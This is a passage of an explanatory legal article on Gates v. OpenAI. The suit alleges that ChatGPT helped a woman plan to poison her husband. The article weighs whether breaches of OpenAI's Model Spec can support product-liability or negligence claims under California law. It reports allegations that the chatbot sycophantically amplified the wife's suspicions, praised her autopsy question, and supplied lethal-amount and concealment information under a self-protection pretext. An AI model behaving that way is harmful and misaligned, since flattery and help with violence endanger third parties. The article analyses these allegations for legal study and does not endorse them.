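# Gates v. OpenAI: whether breaking a published Model Spec can prove product liability or negligence

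## Background: the Model Spec and the law of defective products

*Gates v. OpenAI* is a civil lawsuit that James Gates filed in San Francisco in November 2026 against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife, Cheryl Gates, plan to poison him. He also alleges that ChatGPT's replies broke rules that OpenAI had published for its models in a document called the Model Spec. Cheryl Gates no longer faces criminal charges, and no court has found that a poisoning took place.

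Whether a company can owe damages because its AI broke the company's own published rules depends on what kind of document the Model Spec is and what California law requires an injured person to prove.

### The Model Spec

A behavior specification is a developer's written statement of what its AI model should help with, what it should refuse, and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Developers train a language model on examples and feedback rather than writing each reply themselves, and somebody has to decide which replies to reward. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish such documents. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic calls its version a constitution and uses it in training, but warns in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the model's outputs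 might not always live up to it.

OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024 and has since revised it in dated versions. In its announcement of the latest version, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI calls it "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The Spec is fairly clearly the work of the company rather than of one engineer. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone on the staff can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and stakeholders from across the company approve the final wording. Legal and communications staff give input along with the researchers.

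The Model Spec's audience is harder to identify. In the April 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the overview was mainly for human readers and that the rest consisted of "direct instructions to the model". By March 2026, OpenAI was describing the primary audience as people: its own employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. Employees train and test models against the document, and outsiders can use it to tell whether an odd reply is a mistake or intended. The difference matters legally because an instruction to a model looks like part of the product's design, a target for staff looks more like an internal safety standard, and a description for the public starts to look like a promise about what the company sells. OpenAI has described the Spec in all three ways at one time or another.

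OpenAI has never described the Model Spec as a guarantee. It stated in the 2025 text that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and it wrote in a 2026 essay that the Spec usually aims zero to three months ahead of the models' current behavior. A reply that breaks the Spec therefore shows that the model fell short of OpenAI's target, but is not enough on its own to show that anyone at the company was careless.

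The Spec is built around an order of authority that OpenAI calls the chain of command. In the April 2025 version, platform rules come first. OpenAI sets them, and neither developers nor users can override them. They are mostly prohibitions, and they cover conduct that could cause direct physical harm to people or break the law. Instructions from developers, the business customers who build their own applications on OpenAI's models, come second, and instructions from users come third. Guidelines come last, and even context can implicitly override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly waived the guideline against swearing. OpenAI has since renamed the top levels, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 revision with its predecessor and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

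Whether a reply breached the Model Spec can depend on the level of the rule. The user may have been entitled to switch off a default rule, and if the user did so, the reply did not breach it. Nothing the user typed can excuse a reply that broke a top-level rule.

The Model Spec is separate from OpenAI's usage policies, which bind the people who use its services. *Usage policies* (2026) prohibits using them for violence or illicit activities, among other things, and people who do so may lose access. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help in hurting another person breaks the usage policies, and if the model gives that help, its reply departs from the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that the Spec describes only the model, while ChatGPT also includes memory, monitoring and enforcement of the usage policies. A plaintiff who thinks OpenAI should have noticed a dangerous conversation and stepped in may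 therefore be complaining about a part of ChatGPT that the Spec does not cover.

### Negligence

Take a table saw. Its maker publishes safety rules for its own saws, and one of them is that the blade will not turn while the guard is up. The owner's manual, a different document, tells owners never to lift the guard during a cut. An owner lifts it anyway, the blade keeps turning, and a helper standing at the bench loses a finger. (The published rules play the part of the Model Spec here, and the manual that of the usage policies.)

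To win a negligence claim, the helper must prove that the maker owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that there was real harm. The harm is clear here. Duty is usually not difficult to prove either, since a manufacturer generally owes care to people its product foreseeably puts at risk, including a bystander who neither bought nor used the saw.

The parties mostly dispute breach. The jury compares what the company did with the standard of care, which is the care a reasonable company would have taken in its place. It might consider how the company tested the switch that cuts the power and whether customers had complained. The published rule is relevant because it suggests that the company had seen the danger and thought it could prevent it, but a separate line of cases addresses how much weight a company's own rules can carry. A maker that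 tested properly and had no reason to expect the failure should win on this claim, even if the product injured someone.

In California, a breach causes harm if it was a substantial factor in bringing that harm about. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), Terri Soule's ankles broke in a collision when the front wheel of her Camaro tore loose and crushed the floor under her feet. General Motors asked the judge to tell the jury that a defect does not cause injuries that would have happened without it, and the judge refused. The Supreme Court of California held that the judge should have instructed the jury on this point, but it found the error harmless and upheld her award of $1.65 million. *Soule* was a defect case, but a defendant in a negligence case can make the same argument. The saw's maker would try to show that the helper's hand was already in the blade before any switch could have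 stopped it. It might also blame the owner, since a later act by someone else, especially a crime, can sometimes count as a superseding cause and relieve the earlier wrongdoer of liability.

Negligence per se makes breach easier to prove when the defendant has violated a law. Suppose a state safety regulation requires a cut-off switch on every table saw, and a saw that injured someone lacked one. Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume that the maker failed to take due care if the violation caused the injury, the regulation aims to prevent that kind of injury, and the injured person belongs to the group it protects. The maker can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. Only violating a statute, an ordinance or a public body's regulation can trigger the presumption. The Model Spec is a company's own set of rules,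 so a plaintiff who wants to use the presumption against OpenAI has to find a law that the company broke.

### Strict liability and the two tests of design defect

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, however careful the manufacturer was. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective. California adopted this rule in 1963 in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a lathe that threw a piece of wood into its operator.

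The simplest kind of defect is a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked switch in one saw out of ten thousand. A jury can spot it by comparing that saw with the maker's plans or with the other saws. This comparison can't reveal a design defect, because the plans and every saw built from them share the same fault.

The distinction between manufacturing and design defects is hard to apply to behavior specifications. The Model Spec is about the closest thing there is to a published plan for how ChatGPT should answer, so a reply that breaks it resembles a manufacturing defect, a departure from what the maker intended. But people using the same version of a model are talking to copies of one trained system, and if that system tends to give bad replies, the problem seems to lie in the design. Plaintiffs have mostly alleged design defects. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates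 Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve suits, coordinated by a San Francisco court in February 2026, that challenge, among other things, the chatbot's "sycophantic design", its readiness to flatter and agree. In a design claim, departure from the Spec cannot prove the defect by itself, and the plaintiff has to meet one of two tests.

California's two tests for a design defect come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped clear, and a falling piece of lumber struck him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilizing arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The jury found for the defendants after the judge told it that the loader was defective only if it was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". The Supreme Court of California reversed. It held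 that a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. It also held that a product must be judged by its reasonably foreseeable uses, not only its intended ones. A manual that forbids lifting a machine's guard therefore does not rule out liability if the maker could foresee that people would lift it, and the same applies to OpenAI's ban on violent uses. The 2025 Model Spec even lists advice that helps a user carry out a violent act among the risks it is meant to address.

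The consumer-expectations test is favorable to plaintiffs when the product is simple. For example, a bus passenger thrown from her seat on a sharp turn needed no expert to argue that there should have been a bar to grab. *Soule* limited the test to cases where users' everyday experience of a product is enough to show that its design fell below minimum safety assumptions, so the test did not apply to a wheel assembly that collapsed in a crash.

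*Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) shows how tight the limit can be. The California Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that ended Mallory Harcourt's case before it reached the jury. Harcourt had left the key fob in her new Tesla, which had no start button. Her two-year-old climbed in, shifted the car into drive and pinned her against a wall. She argued that ordinary people do not expect a toddler to be able to start and drive a car. That is surely true, but the trial judge faulted her for making sweeping statements instead of identifying specific features of the car about which consumers hold safety expectations. She had also given up the risk-benefit test before trial, so she could not rely on that test instead.

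The helper with the missing finger might do better than Harcourt, since most people understand a guard and a blade. It is hard to say how a claim about a chatbot would fare. Nearly everybody would expect a chatbot not to help someone hurt them, but nearly everybody would share Harcourt's expectation too, and a judge could decide that ordinary users have no idea how reliably a language model can be made to refuse. The Model Spec does not obviously solve this problem, because the test is based on common experience of the product, and few of ChatGPT's users are likely to have read the document.

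That leaves the risk-benefit test, which is probably more natural for a complicated product. In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California said a jury may weigh how grave and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its buyers. The plaintiff has to show only that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, because it holds most of the technical evidence. The jury judges with hindsight, and reasonable precautions are no defense. In the saw example, the published rule would be useful evidence of feasibility, because a company that tells the public its blades stop when the guard goes up will struggle to argue that such a switch could not be built.

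The National Law Review suggests that AI may fit this analysis badly, because no particular line of code produces a particular reply, which makes it hard to identify the design choice that should have been different. The point has some merit, but in California this difficulty may hurt the developer more than the plaintiff, because once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the developer must justify the design. The plaintiff may still struggle to show causation. All of this also assumes that ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI disputes, calling it a software-based service in its court filings.

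A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a risk that it knew or could have known about, given the best scientific knowledge of the time. *Barker* gives the example of a telescope sold with inadequate instructions for fitting its sun filter. If the saw company had reports that its switch stuck in cold weather and told nobody, the helper has a claim of this kind even if the design was otherwise sound. The published rule makes the company's position worse, since an owner who relied on it had read the opposite of a warning. OpenAI could reply that it warned people by admitting in the Spec's overview that its models fall short of the Spec. It is doubtful that one sentence in the overview of a long technical document adequately warns people chatting on their phones. It does even less for a bystander, who has no reason to open the document.

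### Complaints and demurrers

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what he says happened and the legal claims he bases on it. Nobody has tested these allegations at that point. The plaintiff's lawyers choose which facts to include and, in a case about a chatbot, which messages to quote.

In a California court the defendant can respond with a demurrer, a motion arguing that the complaint fails in law even if every fact in it is true. The judge accepts the alleged facts for the sake of argument, though not the plaintiff's legal conclusions, and asks whether they add up to a claim. The saw's maker could use a demurrer to argue that a rule on its website creates no legal duty. It could not use one to argue that the switch worked. (Federal courts use a motion to dismiss for much the same purpose, and some of the AI rulings come from there.)

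If the judge sustains the demurrer, the claim fails, although plaintiffs often get a chance to amend it. If the judge overrules the demurrer, the claim goes forward because the story, if true, would justify a trial. This is not a finding that the company did wrong, although news reports sometimes present it as one. The two sides then exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. The helper does not have to start proving that the blade was turning with the guard up until this stage.

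## The Gates complaint: what it alleges and what it claims

### The illness, the note and the criminal case

James Gates works in cybersecurity and lives in Charlotte, North Carolina. His estranged wife, Cheryl Gates, was a pediatric occupational therapist for the local public schools, and they have two young children. He says he fell violently ill in July 2025 after drinking sodas and energy drinks at home. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*, he describes heart symptoms, abdominal pain and "confusion so profound he could not form coherent text messages". Police later dated the alleged poisonings to 12 July and 18 August. NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025), which quotes the police affidavit, reports that he did not seek medical treatment.

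In September 2025 he found a handwritten note, which he attributes to his wife. It had two reminders at the top, "clear all convos" and "log out of chat GPT", and listed substances and planned amounts, some of them marked "lethal". He took it to the police.

News reports differ on when he first suspected anything. Daily Pioneer dates his suspicion to the note, but V101.1's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026), which the Sacramento radio station tagged as AI-assisted, dates it to July. This could matter at trial, because if he suspected poison in July, rather than merely feeling sick, he had a reason to keep the can and see a doctor.

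Detectives searched the couple's home and went through email, ChatGPT, Meta and Apple records. They collected syringes, droppers, scales, a capsule-filling kit and medications from Cheryl Gates's workspace. They stated in the affidavit that she had used ChatGPT between 8 July and 29 September to research drug combinations that could kill or incapacitate, and that she had also researched plant poisons, including oleander.

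Police first arrested her on 7 October, for stalking and damage to property, according to CBS News' *North Carolina school therapist accused of trying to poison husband's energy drink*, which cites the local station WBTV. She had allegedly broken her husband's window and put a tracking device on his vehicle. Police released her and arrested her again three days later. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *CMS Employee Charged with Attempted Murder* (2025) lists the two earlier charges along with attempted murder and contaminating food or drink to incapacitate someone. James Gates applied for custody of the children on 8 October, between the two arrests, and OpenAI's lawyers may bring this up to question his motives.

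Court TV's *School therapist accused of poisoning husband’s energy drink* quotes the arrest warrant, in which police alleged that she put prescription medications in her husband's energy drink "with the intention of causing a blackout condition or incapacitation". That wording fits the contamination charge better than the attempted murder charge, which requires an intent to kill. The difference matters less in the civil case, because James Gates could recover for being drugged if OpenAI's carelessness helped someone do it, even if nobody meant to kill him.

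Prosecutors dropped the attempted murder and contamination charges in April 2026. Daily Pioneer, citing state court filings, attributes this to insufficient evidence, and V101.1 reports that no charges are now pending. Gates sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 5 November 2026 (*Gates v. OpenAI Inc.*, No. CGC-26-641965). Cheryl Gates's lawyer did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the suit, so the public account of what happened in the household comes almost entirely from her husband and the police.

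### What ChatGPT allegedly did

Gates says his wife first used ChatGPT for work, parenting and household questions, then over several months began to confide in it about her marriage. He alleges that it became an "echo chamber and amplifier" for her growing belief that he was spying on her and planned to leave her and the children with nothing. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit also treats her belief that he was abusive as a delusion.

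This allegation of sycophancy is hard to judge because ChatGPT had only Gates's account of the marriage. Some people who tell a chatbot that their husband is watching them are right, and a model that always responded with doubt would harm them. Gates would do better to show that ChatGPT added to her suspicions, or treated guesses as facts, than to show that it was sympathetic.

She later asked whether oleander was poisonous. She presented her questions as self-protection, saying that her husband might feed her the leaves without her noticing. Screenshots filed with the complaint reportedly show ChatGPT explaining how dangerous the plant is and how someone might hide it. When she asked whether it would show up in an autopsy report, ChatGPT assured her that she was "asking it for exactly the right reason".

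A person who fears being poisoned would obviously want to know whether a plant is toxic, what the symptoms are and whom to call. It is much less clear how knowing ways to hide the poison would protect her. The autopsy question is even stranger, since the answer could help her only after her death, although a frightened person might want to know that her killer would be caught. Each question has an innocent reading, but Gates presumably argues that the sequence should have alerted a well-designed system. Whether the Model Spec required the model to treat the sequence as a warning depends on the exact wording of its rules.

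The most serious allegations concern the last stage. Gates alleges that ChatGPT "encouraged, planned and helped to execute and conceal" the attempt on his life, giving detailed help on amounts, where to buy dangerous substances and how to avoid discovery. Law360 reports the allegation that it produced a "personalized plan". But the most striking reply in the coverage, the one about the autopsy, comes from the self-protection stage, and it is unclear whether Cheryl Gates ever stopped claiming that she was the one in danger. If she told ChatGPT that she wanted to hurt her husband and it helped her, OpenAI would have trouble defending the reply under any standard. If she kept claiming to be in danger, OpenAI can argue that a user deceived its model, and Gates would have to show that the deception was easy to detect.

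The suit blames GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, according to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*. The Model Spec allegation is less well documented. Neither Daily Pioneer nor V101.1 mentions the Spec in its account of the suit, and it is unconfirmed which provisions Gates relies on.

### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

Daily Pioneer reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called safety a top priority and said the company had banned Cheryl Gates and given information to the police for their investigation. OpenAI also says it has since expanded its crisis resources and strengthened ChatGPT's safety features.

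The statement leaves out when OpenAI banned her. If the ban came before the police contacted OpenAI, the company's own monitoring had presumably found the conversations, and Gates will ask how long it took to act on them. If the ban came afterwards, he can argue that no one at the company noticed weeks of alarming messages. The ban is not an admission that the replies were defective, since OpenAI can ban a user simply for breaking its usage policies.

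Gates might be able to use OpenAI's later safety features as evidence for strict liability but not for negligence. California's Evidence Code does not let a plaintiff use improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), however, the Supreme Court of California held that this rule does not apply to strict liability.

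In other pending cases, chatbot companies have argued that their output is protected speech outside product liability law, and they have denied direct responsibility for their users' crimes. OpenAI will probably make both arguments here. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after being served with the complaint, so OpenAI's answer or demurrer was not due before early December even if Gates served it the day he filed. Whether either side has filed anything since 5 November is unconfirmed.

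It is also unconfirmed whether the case will join the coordinated proceeding. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), dated 3 February, brings together suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco, and a party to a later suit can ask to have that suit added. If Gates's suit joined them, one judge could decide shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, for all the cases. Gates would still need separate evidence about what happened in Charlotte.

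### The causes of action

A cause of action is a legal ground for recovery. A plaintiff can base several on the same facts and needs to succeed on only one. According to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026), Gates's complaint brings nine causes of action against OpenAI and Altman. The titles of all nine are unconfirmed.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from another suit against OpenAI and Altman in the same court, contains seven counts. Most are standard in a product case, so Gates probably pleads several of them too, but this is an inference. The table applies the *Lines* counts to the facts Gates reportedly alleges.

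| Count in *Lines* (unconfirmed for Gates) | What Gates would have to prove | Reported allegations that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | ChatGPT's design failed the consumer-expectations test, or it caused his injury and OpenAI cannot show that its benefits outweigh its risks | ChatGPT reinforced his wife's suspicions and then helped her plan |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | OpenAI knew or could have known of a danger that ordinary users would not recognize, and the lack of an adequate warning caused his injury | Ordinary use turned into reliance on ChatGPT as a confidant |
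| Negligence, design | A reasonable developer would have designed the system differently, and the failure to do so was a substantial factor in his injury | OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety |
| Negligence, failure to warn | A reasonable developer would have warned people, and a warning would have made a difference | The same reliance on ChatGPT as a confidant |
| Negligence under the business code | If this works as negligence per se, OpenAI broke a law that protects people like him from this kind of injury | No particular law reported |
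| Unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice cost him money or property | Financial harm, so far unspecified |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI took on a task that protects others and did it carelessly, and this raised the risk, or someone relied on OpenAI, or OpenAI had taken over another's duty | Possibly OpenAI's monitoring of users, depending on when it banned her |

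The design counts look the most promising, since they match the story Gates tells. The warning counts are weaker. If Cheryl Gates was planning to poison her husband, it is hard to think of an on-screen warning that would have stopped her. Gates could argue instead that a warning in the spring, before the planning began, might have made Cheryl trust ChatGPT less about her marriage, but a jury would have to guess how she would have reacted.

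Negligent undertaking could give the Model Spec a larger role. Gates might argue that OpenAI took on the job of protecting people like him when it published rules against helping with violence. He would still have to show that OpenAI's carelessness made him less safe than if it had never taken on the job, or that someone relied on OpenAI to do it. Gates himself probably wasn't relying on the Model Spec. The remaining route, taking over another's duty, seems a poor fit. A claim about monitoring may be more natural, because watching for dangerous users is a task a company can do badly.

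The unfair competition count would not give Gates damages for an injury. California's statute only lets private plaintiffs recover money the defendant took from them and ask for an injunction. If only his wife had an account, OpenAI may never have taken any money from him. An injunction could still matter to a plaintiff who wants a court to order changes to ChatGPT.

None of the listed causes of action is for breaking a Model Spec, so Gates could use the Spec only as evidence for one of them.

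### Whether Gates accuses OpenAI of conspiracy

The allegation that ChatGPT "encouraged" and "helped to execute" the plan resembles an accusation of aiding a crime. It is unconfirmed whether Gates pleads aiding and abetting or conspiracy among his nine counts, or uses this language only to describe what a defective product did.

In California, aiding and abetting requires knowing that another person is committing a wrong and giving them substantial assistance or encouragement. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit the wrong. It makes each member of the group liable for a wrong that one of them commits, but it is not a separate cause of action.

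Both theories require Gates to show that someone at OpenAI knew what was happening. Courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees and officers know, and a language model is neither. Gates could argue that OpenAI chose to let software handle these conversations and should not benefit from the lack of human involvement. This argument has some moral force, but accepting it would require a court to extend existing rules. Gates would have a stronger case for knowledge if OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the account and an employee had read the messages before the alleged poisonings. On the question of knowledge, negligence requires only that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger, so Gates would lose little by leaving out conspiracy.

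### Altman, damages and North Carolina law

Gates's allegations about what Altman personally did are unconfirmed. Under California law, a chief executive is liable for his company's wrongs only if he took part in the wrongful conduct himself, or directed or authorized it. The general charge that OpenAI preferred engagement to safety would probably not be enough against Altman. Gates would need to identify a decision that Altman made or approved, such as releasing a model despite a specific warning, and connect it to the replies his wife received. Lines also sued Altman, so naming him as a defendant does not suggest that Gates has unusual evidence about him.

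V101.1 reports that Gates seeks unspecified damages for physical, emotional and financial harm. We can't infer how much he wants from the missing figure, because California does not allow plaintiffs to state an amount in a personal injury complaint. Whether he also seeks punitive damages or an injunction is unconfirmed. Punitive damages would require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so carelessness alone would not be enough.

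A win might also bring smaller damages than expected. In California, a defendant pays damages for pain and emotional distress only in proportion to its share of the fault, and a jury can assign fault to someone who is not a defendant. If jurors decided that Cheryl Gates had poisoned her husband, they would probably assign much of the fault to her, reducing what OpenAI pays. OpenAI could still owe the full amount of his economic losses, such as lost income and medical bills, but he may have few medical bills because he sought no treatment. If her acts were a superseding cause, OpenAI would not be liable at all.

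Gates also faces a risk because he lives in North Carolina and his alleged injury happened there. A California court does not automatically apply its own law. If the two states' laws conflict, it weighs each state's interest in having its rule applied. A North Carolina statute rules out strict liability in product cases, and the state's traditional negligence rule can defeat a plaintiff whose own carelessness contributed to his injury. If OpenAI persuaded the judge to use North Carolina law, the design tests from *Barker* would no longer apply and Gates would have to prove negligence. Gates could reasonably answer that OpenAI is a California company and designed ChatGPT there. It is unknown whether OpenAI will raise the issue.

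### Can Gates prove that anyone poisoned him?

V101.1 reports that prosecutors dropped the case because they could not prove an "overt act", and that investigators cited missing medical documentation and a lack of preserved physical evidence. This explanation is more detailed than the "insufficient evidence" in the court filings, and it deserves some caution because of how the station produced the article. But it fits the 2025 reporting. NTD had noted that Gates sought no treatment, and police did not immediately answer when CBS News asked whether he had drunk the contaminated beverage.

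In North Carolina, a criminal attempt requires an act that goes beyond preparation. Researching drugs, buying equipment and writing a list could all count as preparation, while putting a drug in someone's drink would go beyond it. Prosecutors apparently had plenty of evidence of preparation but too little of any further act.

A civil plaintiff has a lower standard of proof to meet. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while Gates has to show only that his account is more likely true than not. Jurors who thought there was a 70 percent chance that his wife had drugged him would have to acquit her in a criminal trial, but they could accept his account in a civil one. The dismissal does not bind him either, since no court decided whether the poisoning happened. (The charges don't help him for the same reason.)

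But the lower standard changes only how sure the jury must be. Gates still has to prove that he was poisoned, which the prosecutors did not have to do, because a person can be guilty of attempted murder even if the victim never swallows any poison. To recover for a poisoning, Gates has to show that he swallowed something, that it made him ill, and that ChatGPT's help was a substantial factor. He has to show this with the same gaps in the evidence that the prosecutors had.

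Medical causation may be the hardest part to prove. California courts generally expect an expert to testify that the alleged cause was probably, not just possibly, the real one. Without medical records, the expert would have to rely on Gates's description, any messages he sent while he was ill, and the medications that police collected. His symptoms could have many causes. For example, the caffeine in energy drinks, which he says he had been drinking, can cause jitteriness and a racing heart.

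It is unclear what evidence Gates gave police, and OpenAI's lawyers will certainly want to know. Police stated in the 2025 affidavit that he had provided evidence of a foreign substance in his drink on both dates. If that was a laboratory result or a saved can, it is odd that investigators later complained of a lack of preserved evidence. If it was a photograph or his own account of a strange taste, the affidavit overstated it.

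Gates has good circumstantial evidence if it is what he says it is. The note, which he says is in his wife's handwriting, connects a list of drugs with ChatGPT. Her messages may also help show what she did. Judges often exclude statements made outside court, but California generally allows evidence of a person's stated plan to show that she later acted on it. A detailed plan, followed within days by a matching illness, could well persuade a jury that the illness was no coincidence.

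Her testimony would be the most direct evidence, but she may not give it. Prosecutors can often refile dropped charges, so she has a good reason to refuse to answer questions. If she refuses, California law does not let the jury draw an inference against either side from her silence.

To prove causation, Gates needs evidence that he was poisoned and that the model gave replies about the drugs his wife allegedly put in the drink. The exchange that has attracted attention was about oleander, but police alleged that the drink contained prescription medications. If the drink contained no oleander, that exchange did not make him ill, although it might show how readily the model gave such advice.

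To prove causation, he also needs replies that ChatGPT wrote before the illnesses. Police traced the drug research back to 8 July, four days before the first alleged poisoning, and it continued until 29 September, six weeks after the second. Nothing ChatGPT wrote after 18 August can have caused either illness. Earlier conversations about the marriage might count, but Gates would have to persuade the jury that they led to the poisoning and didn't just precede it. If OpenAI still has the full logs, their timestamps may show how much of the conversation he can use.

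## What the Model Spec said in 2025, and whether the alleged replies broke it

### Which version applied

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and issued what it called a major update on 12 February 2025. The announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), said that the update reinforced the company's commitment to intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions" and kept guardrails against real harm in place. OpenAI released another version on 11 April. *SpecEval* (2025), a September paper on how closely models follow such documents, lists these three versions and none after April.

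The April version was therefore current on 8 July, when police say Cheryl Gates began researching drugs, and on the dates of both alleged poisonings. If OpenAI issued a September version, it came after both illnesses. The OpenAI (2025) version dated 27 October came after her arrest. The February 2025 version could matter for the earlier conversations about her marriage, since her husband says she confided in ChatGPT over several months, some of which may have been before 11 April. The date of the oleander exchange is unconfirmed.

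The publication date may not settle which version of the Model Spec applies. In the April version, OpenAI told the model to follow "the specific version of the Model Spec that it was trained on" and to ignore earlier and later ones. GPT-4o, which Tom's Guide says the suit blames, came out in May 2024, and OpenAI updated it repeatedly. Nobody outside the company knows which version OpenAI used to train the GPT-4o that was answering users in July 2025, so Gates will probably ask for the training records. He will also want to know which model wrote each reply, because OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, eleven days before the second alleged poisoning. Unless Cheryl Gates had a paid account and switched back, some of the later replies may not have come from GPT-4o.

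The structure of the argument may be much the same whether it relies on the February or the April text. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, describes the February text as a five-level chain of command with one set of specific rules for safety and another for performance. The April text has the same five levels. Individual rules could still differ in wording, and the case may depend on those differences.

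### The provisions that fit the allegations

It is unconfirmed which provisions Gates cites. The table lists provisions of the April version that fit the facts he reportedly alleges, but he may rely on others.

| Provision, April 2025 | Level | What OpenAI told the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Don't provide information hazards | Platform | Give no detailed, usable steps for illicit or harmful acts, whatever the reason for asking |
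| Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior | Platform | Refuse to help once the user indicates illicit intent |
| Assume best intentions | Platform | Give an ambiguous request its innocent reading, within the limits of the other rules |
| Try to prevent imminent real-world harm | Platform | Respond to a danger without judging the user or overstepping |
| Respect the letter and spirit of instructions | Platform | Take account of context, including the user's history where available |
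| Don't be sycophantic | User | Avoid flattery, and don't change a stance just to agree |
| Support users in mental health discussions | User | Show understanding without normalizing harmful behavior |
| Highlight possible misalignments | Guideline | Point out briefly when a conversation seems to run against the user's long-term goals |

A platform rule is firm, but it can still be vague. The rule to try to prevent imminent harm, for example, requires considerable judgment about what counts as a danger and what counts as overstepping. A user-level rule is a default that, unlike a guideline, the user can override only by asking explicitly.

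A breach of the rule on information hazards can be shown with the least guesswork, because the user's purpose is irrelevant to that rule. The illicit-behavior rule is just as firm, but a reader has to know what the user had revealed by that point in the conversation. The guideline on misalignments asks for a brief, respectful remark and then deference to the user's decision. It would be hard to convince a jury that a company did wrong because its software left out such a remark.

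The rule on information hazards had an exception that let the model translate, summarize or tidy up text the user had supplied, but OpenAI told it not to add missing parts to instructions for a harmful act or correct errors in them. If Cheryl Gates pasted in her own plan, OpenAI could not rely on the exception to defend a reply that improved the plan.

### The autopsy question

Cheryl Gates allegedly asked the autopsy question after telling ChatGPT that her husband might feed her oleander. Daily Pioneer quotes only the opening of the reply, which praised her reason for asking. What ChatGPT then told her about autopsies, if anything, is unconfirmed.

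OpenAI's lawyers will probably start with the rule **"Assume best intentions."** If an ambiguous request has a reasonable interpretation that is acceptable, the model should adopt that interpretation and not judge the user. The interpretation doesn't have to be the most likely one. Suppose that of every hundred people who sent exactly these messages, forty were planning a poisoning and sixty were afraid of one. OpenAI's wording favors answering all hundred, unless another rule forbids the answer.

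OpenAI illustrated the rule with shoplifting. The model should refuse to give tips for getting away with it, but should tell a store owner which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as a store owner. A woman who asks how someone might poison her resembles the store owner. OpenAI added that it considers the resulting abuse "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", which it would deal with under its usage policies. That sentence helps the defense because OpenAI published it three months before James Gates first fell ill.

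The comparison is weaker for the autopsy question than for the earlier ones, because asking whether an autopsy would reveal the poison is closer to asking whether a thief would get away. The acceptable reply in OpenAI's example also lists methods without giving detailed instructions, so a frightened user was entitled to less than a full explanation.

A good purpose doesn't make forbidden help acceptable either. OpenAI gave the example of a user who wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help with the forgery and offer to help with the claim another way. Similarly, the model could have declined to discuss detection and helped a frightened woman protect herself.

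Gates could also point to OpenAI's rule that when two platform-level principles conflict, "the model should default to inaction". He might argue that the presumption of good intentions conflicted with the restrictions meant to prevent harm, so the model should not have answered. But OpenAI can reply that these rules don't conflict, because the presumption applies only to what the restrictions allow. If the restrictions forbade the answer, the presumption never applied, and if they allowed it, there was no conflict to resolve. OpenAI seems to be right, so the result depends on the restrictions themselves.

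**Don't provide information hazards.** Some information has both harmful and legitimate uses. OpenAI told the model to give such information neutrally and to leave out detailed steps and calculations, and any "strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm". Parents and pet owners need neutral facts like the toxicity of a common garden plant. Whether a toxin is detectable after death is also a fact, which anyone can look up in a forensic medicine textbook.

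But a reply can break the rule even if the information in it is public. OpenAI made no exception for informational or historical questions, and its own example, a recipe for methamphetamine, is presumably in print somewhere. The chance of being caught is also highly strategic information for a poisoner. A lot depends on the missing part of the reply. If ChatGPT told her that a poisoning would be discovered, the answer might have deterred one. If it told her what makes discovery less likely, the reply broke the rule, and her motive would not excuse it.

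The screenshots filed with the complaint look worse for OpenAI than the autopsy reply does, because they reportedly cover how much oleander could be fatal and how someone might hide it. Stating a quantity is not automatically a breach, since a poison-control service might give a worried parent a rough idea of the danger. A reply that also explains concealment is much harder to defend as safety advice, and the rule would cover it if it was detailed enough to act on.

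**Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior.** Under this rule, OpenAI told the model to refuse when users "indicate illicit intent". It is disputable whether Cheryl Gates showed such intent before she asked about the autopsy.

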